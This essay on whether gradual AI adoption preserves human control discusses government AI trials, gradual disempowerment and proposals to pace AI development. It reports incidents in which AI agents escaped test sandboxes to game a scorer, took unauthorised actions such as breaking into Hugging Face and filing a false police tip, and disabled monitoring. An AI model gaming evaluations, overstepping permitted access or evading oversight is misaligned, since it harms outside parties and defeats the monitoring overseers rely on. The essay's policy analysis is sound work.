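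Several checks worked, but none stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. From 2017 tribunal members ruled in individual cases that it could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, so no higher court considered the question, and it kept sending demands. It conceded the point in the Federal Court only in November 2019, after unlawfully claiming more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. An institution can learn from appeals only if somebody compares the results and has the authority and the will to act on them.

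In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It used a risk model to select some applications for checking, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority often made parents repay a whole year's benefits over a small mistake. The courts were part of the problem, because the country's highest administrative court upheld these repayments until 2019.

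Both failures took years to correct, even though a competent official could have worked through the rules on paper. Robodebt lasted about four years, as long as the period of unusual growth that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. A ministry could learn from one such failure in that time, but probably not from a series of them.

### What government trials have measured

Most published government trials concern drafting, summarising and searching, and they measure how much time staff think they save. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has the strongest design. It compares users of Microsoft's AI assistant with colleagues who didn't have it, adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. But the licences went to volunteers and nominees, so the users may have differed from their colleagues in other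 ways.

The larger British trial had no comparison group, though a minister presented it to the UK Parliament (2025) as a landmark experiment. Other figures come from a trial at the business ministry, covered in Civil Service World's *Copilot*, and from two staff surveys, reported in Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* and UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week*.

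| Trial or survey | People | Comparison group | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot across 12 British organisations, late 2024 | 20,000 | none | 26 minutes saved a day | Department for Work and Pensions |
| Copilot at the British benefits ministry, 2024–25 | 3,549 users | yes, but not random | 19 minutes saved a day | Department for Work and Pensions |
| Copilot at the British business ministry | 1,000 | none | small time savings, no evidence of higher productivity | Civil Service World |
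| British civil service survey, 2025 | 343,961 | none | 27% say AI saves them an hour or more a week | Head Topics |
| Japanese government AI platform, 2026 | 6,439 | none | 110 minutes saved a week; 35% saw hardly any change | UA.News |

Nineteen minutes is about 4 percent of a working day, and the Japanese figure is similar. But a ministry can't tell from time savings alone whether its officials caught the AI's mistakes. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, explains that this is hard to measure because public bodies often have no collection of past questions with good, correct answers to compare a chatbot's answers with. Until they build such collections, they will find it hard to learn from AI's errors as premise 4 requires.

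The benefits ministry also gave Copilot only to head-office staff, so its trial provides no evidence about AI in jobcentres. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* describes an exception to this focus on office work, a tool that takes notes of probation officers' meetings with offenders. The justice ministry tested it in 2025, ran a pilot and then gave it to every probation officer in February and March 2026. The ministry estimates a saving of 450,000 hours a year. Officers also reported better notes and more attentive conversations, since they no longer had to write while listening. This closely resembles the gradual integration that advocates describe, although the tool only takes notes.

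Staff are best placed to notice an AI tool's errors, so institutions also learn less when staff stop using the tool or have no say in how it is adopted and checked. In a 14-week trial of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. *Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges* (March 2026), from the British civil service union FDA, describes a survey of 2,067 officials. Only 29 percent said anyone had consulted them about AI at work, while 66 percent wanted more influence over how their organisation adopts it.

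### Institutions under pressure in 2026

Scientific publishing has already had to deal with heavy use of AI, unlike most benefits offices. Scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review, and monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

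A limit per person stops a single author with an AI from submitting dozens of papers, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But the total can still grow if more people submit. The limit also treats careful and thin papers alike, so it restricts AI-assisted submissions without making moderators better at judging them. The organisation calls the limit a stopgap.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further and introduced experimental rules. It had relied on a finished paper as reasonable evidence that its author understood the subject, but its committee noticed that AI had made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Under the rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names. Each paper needs a video of an author explaining the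 work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

These rules come close to gradual integration because they allow AI and hold a person responsible for the result. They have not reduced the workload. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as at each of the two previous conferences. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all once would take about 280 hours. An author could also rehearse an AI-written explanation, so reviewers may eventually need to ask questions live.

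New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, restricted AI instead. New York banned students in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). Schools have good reason to hesitate, because a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test whether AI causes students to learn more or less, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

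The bans give districts time to run trials, so that they can return to AI with better rules. If districts don't run trials, their teachers will have less experience with AI when the bans end, and students will have used it at home without their teachers' help.

The maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, had the shortest deadline. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and the maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would act before websites could install the fixes, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). By 26 October, attackers had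 broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026).

Software security absorbed AI better than the schools or arXiv did. Researchers already reported flaws privately and maintainers already issued fixes, so AI sped up an existing procedure. The British government has since used AI the same way on its own systems. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (December 2026) reports that a pilot across 18 departments led to repairs of every critical weakness it found. Attackers can use AI too, and the prime minister said there were signs that AI had helped someone attack the benefits ministry.

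Software flaws are unusually easy to repair because a few maintainers can write one patch for every website to install. When Australia found an equally serious flaw in its benefits rules, it had to trace hundreds of thousands of people and repay them.

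## Whether gradual integration keeps people in control

Premise 5 of the gradual case is that the world will be able to manage drastic change when it comes. A ministry could adopt weak AI early, learn from every mistake, and still have nobody who can overrule the stronger system that comes next. The premise therefore depends on how much power people still have once AI does most of the work.

### Why a gradual path should be safer

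Engineers are more likely to notice a dangerous change if they alter a system a little at a time than if they replace it all at once. If a hospital lets AI draft discharge letters, it may discover that the AI invents dosages at a stage when a pharmacist still reads every letter. This protection depends on stronger AI failing in much the same ways as weaker AI and not hiding its failures. Christiano warned in his Hinton Lectures that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Correcting small errors could then remove the visible ones and leave the hidden ones in place.

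A gradual takeoff should also leave many companies and governments with similar AI, so that anyone who tried to seize control would meet resistance. But this resistance would be effective only if the others' AI is nearly as capable and their systems don't fail together. If most hospitals and banks run copies of two or three models, one flaw can affect them all. And even if several companies have comparable AI, a few dozen people might control all of it.

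Early accidents could prompt rules before the stakes become too high. That requires someone to notice the accident, trace its cause and tell others, and someone with authority to act before new models make the lesson obsolete.

### Gradual disempowerment

All these protections are meant for AI that does something wrong. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI plots against them and capabilities never jump. Their argument has six steps:

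1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
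5. A system that stops serving people makes the others worse too.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The most original claim in Kulveit and colleagues' paper is that people have influence because others need them. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Someone can buy coffee because she earns money doing work that somebody else wants. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. The paper cites rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

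Institutions don't look after people only because they need them. Many countries care for pensioners and for disabled people who can't work. But those people live among workers who vote, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson disputes the economic part of the argument. He accepts that wages would disappear, but says the income would go to the people who own capital. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax anything AI earned for itself at more than 50 percent. He therefore expects extreme inequality rather than the disempowerment of everyone. A coauthor of the paper replied that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, and that losing one's savings is far worse for somebody who can no longer earn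 a wage. Both points give most people good reason to worry, but they also fit Davidson's prediction that a few owners would stay powerful.

Rising prosperity could hide people's loss of control. Suppose people direct 95 percent of all spending and AI systems direct 5 percent. If people's spending grows by 3 percent a year and AI's by 30 percent, people will be about 80 percent richer after 20 years but will direct only 15 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford land, energy or food. They also describe a scenario in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. A government that judged automation by its effect on wages would see no cause for concern until late in the process.

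Davidson concedes more about culture. Ideas that ruin their believers have tended to die out with the communities that adopted them, but AI could keep such ideas circulating without human believers. He still expects people to limit the damage, because they would remain the main audience and would copy those who were visibly doing well. The author who replied to him doubts this, because people already produce clickbait for money and would use AI to produce more.

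Davidson finds it hardest to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI were truthful and loyal. They would know what was coming, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Another author replies that a leader might knowingly accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI do as it pleases. Once some leaders accepted, the rest would have to make similar deals to keep up.

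The two sides also disagree about how the systems affect one another. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income to replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Davidson asks why prosperous voters wouldn't instead hold the state accountable, given that all three systems start out serving people fairly well. The paper has no model that settles this.

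Davidson guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that people have time to understand and respond to a problem that develops slowly. This assumes they will still be able to respond, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a better reason to expect a response. He complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, even though people who lose jobs or status usually organise. But he isn't wholly reassured by this. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict, so politics could change abruptly even if the technology changes gradually.

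It would be hard to tell from adoption figures whether disempowerment had begun. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that these figures combine uses that strengthen people with uses that weaken them. A doctor who checks her own diagnosis against a chatbot's and a doctor who signs off on whatever it suggests both count as users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that disempowerment could start with teams of people and AI, well before AI works alone. If teams that defer to AI outcompete people working without it, important work may gradually move away from what people value, even while a person is still officially responsible for it.

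*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. A hospital board may keep its formal authority over an AI system, but if no remaining employee could run the wards without that system, the board can't credibly threaten to switch it off.

### Decisive leads in a gradual takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) challenged the assumption that gradual progress keeps power spread out. He supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. By his reading of history, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it at several points in the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the speeds he supposed for AI, a lead of between four months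 and three years should be enough.

Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, even if takeoff was gradual. A company could gain a large enough lead by using everything its rivals published and keeping its own discoveries secret, without inventing more than the rest of the world combined.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose a company is three years ahead when everyone starts to progress ten times as fast. If it stays the same number of ideas ahead, its rivals now need less than four months to catch up. Its lead is still worth only three years of progress at the old speed, and conquest would take a lead worth thirty. The company would have to multiply its lead in ideas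 by ten, which is hard if most of its progress comes from research that its rivals can use too.

Kokotajlo concluded that a widely shared takeoff makes a decisive lead unlikely. But he thought a company would probably gain such a lead if it did about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. If the company could gain control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns, it wouldn't have to defeat one in a war.

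So the danger depends on how much research stays private, and AI that does research could increase that share because, unlike people, it doesn't change employers and take ideas with it. Anthropic already keeps secret much of the evidence about how much it is accelerating, though neither it nor OpenAI has yet moved far ahead of the other.

### Small steps and scrutiny

People tend to examine one dramatic step more carefully than many ordinary ones. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Nobody makes a similar calculation each time a hospital gives AI one more task. If 100 steps each carry an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. A regulator who considers each step separately might approve them all, even if they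 would never approve the combined risk.

Organisations also tend to compare each step with the one before. In a benefits office where AI already recommends decisions and caseworkers nearly always agree, letting the AI decide seems a minor change. By then the caseworkers may be out of practice, so going back would be expensive. Years without a catastrophe also make warnings sound alarmist, although those years show only that AI has not been dangerous so far.

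But taking 100 steps also lets people stop after any one of them. If the first few cause visible harm, the office can cancel the rest, which it could not do after a single leap. The objection is strongest for harms that don't show up at first. Jedlička describes one such theory by Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. In this theory, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption would each weaken institutions a little, until together they caused a collapse.

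### The COVID-19 pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic showed that institutions can act quickly against a threat that everybody can see. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised a vaccine that December, far faster than any earlier vaccine had been developed and authorised. Governments closed schools and paid millions of people to stay at home within weeks, when changing a benefits rule would normally take them years.

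Many governments nevertheless acted late. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty COVID-19 test kits, while federal rules kept many other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. Several European governments waited to act until Italian hospitals were overwhelmed. When infections double every three days, a two-week delay leads to about 25 times as many infections.

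South Korea is the best evidence that countries learn from small disasters. After an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the country changed its laws so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. The lessons from MERS applied to COVID-19 because the viruses were similar, and South Korea had more than four years to prepare. Most countries without a recent outbreak had changed little. Countries were also slow to act together, and members of the World Health Organization did not adopt an agreement on pandemics until May 2025.

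AI may be a harder case than the virus. Nobody profited from the virus spreading, whereas AI companies and their customers profit from each new model. New Zealand could protect itself for a long time by closing its borders, but a careful country can't easily shut out the effects of AI built elsewhere.

### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exam escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exam's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customers' models or data.

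Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control. If he is right, this was the kind of accident that the case for gradual integration predicts, an early and limited version of a much worse one.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI's monitoring of its agents had revealed it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. It has since admitted that earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

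Anthropic responded to that disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Fortune (2026). It found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, but the earliest incidents dated from April.

In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In one case, Claude had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the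 tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | at its height 11–13 July | 20 July | about a week |
| Claude's earliest unauthorised access | April | late July | about three months |
| Claude's false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

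The companies responded fairly quickly once they knew. OpenAI tightened its test environments and monitoring, and gave three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, six days on its premises. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Anthropic built an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test and alerts a person. It also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, and later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both companies paused some training.

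But Anthropic's first review covered cybersecurity tests, and the false tip came from a different kind of test, which the company didn't stop until late September. Fixing the first kind of test did not reveal the same weakness elsewhere. Anthropic itself identified a more general problem, which was that Claude was willing to take harmful actions when narrowly pursuing a task. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

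Governments took longer to act. In September, President Trump had technology leaders sign an agreement to police themselves, which he called "morally binding". California opened an investigation that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 18 weeks after the break-in peaked. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 of those incidents public. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents. If these allegations are true, other companies and regulators could learn from only about a third of the incidents.

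Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The 80 cases are the company's own count of lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled yet. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state's demands for court orders and for any profits from the alleged violations could matter much more.

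People did learn from these accidents, and the companies published more than they had to. The weak point was detection. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first, and the other two delays lasted months. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint also cites OpenAI's finding that agents working inside the company were able to disable its monitoring. If AI agents disable the monitoring that would reveal an accident, the institution can't learn from it.

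### The same risks under gradual and fast takeoff

| Risk | In a gradual takeoff | In a fast takeoff | Where it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control | Developers can study weaker versions, and rivals' AI may resist | One company's checks may decide the outcome | Fast |
| Power becomes concentrated | Rivals can catch up, but owners gain as wages fall | A lead of months can become overwhelming | Fast |
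| People lose influence by degrees | Institutions have years in which to become dependent | Little dependence builds up before superintelligence | Gradual |
| Accidents | More of them, mostly small enough to repair | Fewer early ones, but the first serious one may be irreversible | Gradual in number, fast in severity |

A gradual takeoff has its clearest advantage against misaligned AI, provided that the weaker versions fail in ways people can see. The table leaves out a disadvantage. After years of integration, AI would already have access to hospital records, payment systems and power grids, so an AI that turned against people would need to break into fewer of them.

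The speed of takeoff affects who gains power. A fast takeoff favours whoever controls the leading project when it happens. A gradual one could enrich a much larger group of shareholders while most people lost their wages. That would be unjust, but it would leave more people able to block a single ruler.

A fast takeoff postpones the risk of gradual disempowerment rather than removing it. If people kept control through the first months of superintelligence, they would then face the same temptation to hand over work to AI, and the AI would be far more capable.

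The worst combination may be a gradual takeoff that turns into a fast one. Institutions could spend five years handing routine work to AI before research accelerated and produced far stronger systems within months. A hospital's experience with the older models might then no longer apply. The hospital would be better prepared if it had kept enough trained people to run its wards without AI and had rehearsed doing so.

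## Slowing AI development so that institutions can adapt

Companies and governments can partly control how gradual a takeoff is. A handful of companies decide when to train a stronger model, when to let their own staff use it and when to sell it, and governments could restrict any of these decisions. For several years OpenAI tried to keep the transition gradual by releasing models early. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that developers would also have to build models more slowly.

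### Releasing models in stages

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. In what it calls iterative deployment, the company would release a model, see how people used and misused it, and apply the lessons to the next one.

The policy depends on premise 1, that very powerful AI will come after AI that is only somewhat weaker. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is why OpenAI at first held back its early language model GPT-2. The company later came to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers able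 to learn from each how to make the next one safe. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated in *Our principles* (2026) that society has to understand and integrate each level of capability, "and that requires time".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejects this way of learning. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. MIRI and OpenAI disagree about whether the worst failures will first appear in harmless forms. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

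Staged release also covers only the models that a company releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so no customer had experience with them. Releasing models gradually can't keep the public familiar with the strongest AI unless the company also limits what it does internally.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a takeoff might start slowly but finish quickly, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

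### Amodei's call and the responses

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and urged lawmakers to catch up with AI. Three months later, he asked AI companies to slow AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The acceleration of AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment could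 greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Pacing, in his sense, means limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves without halting it. He proposes three steps:

1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

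Anthropic committed only to the first step. It offered evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The second step may require the US government to waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay. Thousands of people at AI companies, including many of these leaders' employees, had already signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for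 voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules a few days before Amodei.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the opposite view. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News (quoted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, Free Press Journal). He also told a conference that the industry needed no new laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Huang added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product, but that assurance doesn't cover AI that companies are still testing. Nvidia would lose sales if governments limited computing power.

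President Trump called the danger a hoax and said that fear of AI served China. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he also asked when any industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as criticism of AI leaders' business sense, but such a request could equally suggest that their concern was sincere.

Two weeks later, Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve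 its models.

Anthropic also did not promise to slow down alone. TheZvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic told investors, in documents for its stock market listing, that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Companies word such documents cautiously partly to avoid lawsuits, but this statement leaves investors and regulators no schedule to hold Anthropic to.

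### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy.

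OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

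From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Since then, it has trained such models with no live internet connection. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. A model must also pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work, and another before release.

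The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop important work at short notice and then restart it. They are weaker evidence that stopping makes AI safer, because a model got online in September even though OpenAI had tightened isolation in August. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which was long enough to repair a research system but hardly long enough for a hospital to arrange a training course.

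### What pacing would have to limit

| What to limit | How outsiders could check | How a company could get round the limit | Premise it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Count chips, meter electricity, inspect suppliers' records | Use better algorithms on the same chips | 2 |
| Algorithmic research | Evaluators track the computing power that research agents use and measure each new model | Keep a discovery off the record, or do the work elsewhere | 2 |
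| Internal use | Evaluators read access logs and confirm that a safety review came first | Describe ordinary use as testing | 2 and 3 |
| Release | See what is on sale | Keep improving models internally | 4, at some cost to 3 |

Computing power is the easiest input to AI development to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. But a fixed cap on the computing power used for training loosens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company that trains at the cap can get nine times as much out of the same computing power after two years. To hold capabilities still, regulators would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level, which would subject many smaller developers to the limit. A cap on final training runs would also miss the experiments that use most of a company's research computing.

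Limiting internal use would do more for premise 3. If a company's researchers couldn't use a model until it was nearly ready for sale, hospitals would get AI closer to the strongest in existence. Limiting only release would give a ministry longer to assess each model before the next appeared, but the company's internal models would move further ahead of the ones it sold.

Only people inside a company can properly check its algorithmic research and internal use of AI. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. METR's work at Anthropic is evidence that such evaluators can measure a company's acceleration. But a bank supervisor represents an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish a report, which Anthropic could redact. A binding limit would require evaluators the company can't send away and someone with the power to act on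 their findings.

### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a measure for such limits. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text they have not seen. To calculate log-perplexity, the developer takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averages the results and reverses the sign. A lower value means better predictions.

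OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities are calculated from those scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
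|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go beyond a set score until they can monitor AI behaviour better, then agree on a further limit, and so on. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match a surge in pretraining, which he thinks could come as soon as 2027. One advantage of the score is that a company can measure it before training the model to act as an agent.

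The measure also has weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*. One is that perplexity doesn't account for step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly three years of rapid progress.

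Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could publish a comparable score, 0.819, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Without shared tests, a developer could choose text that makes its model look weaker than it is. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

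*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed industry-wide limits and proposed that the first depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Such a limit ties the pace of AI to progress in safety research. If monitoring improved enough within a month, developers could then continue, even if no court or hospital had adapted.

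### Whether a few years would matter

Noah Smith thinks slowing AI development would be largely pointless if an intelligence explosion is possible. In Noahpinion, he calculates that halving the pace of progress would delay the explosion from 2032 to about 2037, or from 2028 to about 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve one. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts, so the extra years wouldn't make the explosion safe.

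Defenders of pacing can answer that a delay of a few years would give institutions the time they need. South Korea had a little over four years to apply the lessons of MERS, and Australia took about as long to stop Robodebt. At that rate, a delay from 2032 to 2037 allows roughly one cycle of failure and reform, while a delay from 2028 to 2030 allows half of one. Halving the pace of development only doubles the time left, so it adds fewer years when the danger is closer. This reply to Smith is therefore much weaker for anyone who accepts Christiano's dates.

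Smith's argument also assumes that pacing slows everything by the same proportion. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Singh (2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would work differently. Suppose *r* is 1.4 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. At half the pace, each doubling still takes less time than the last, and the model's growth becomes infinite after 67 months instead of 33. If a rule instead required every doubling to take at least six months, software efficiency would double at most 11 times in 67 months, with no acceleration.

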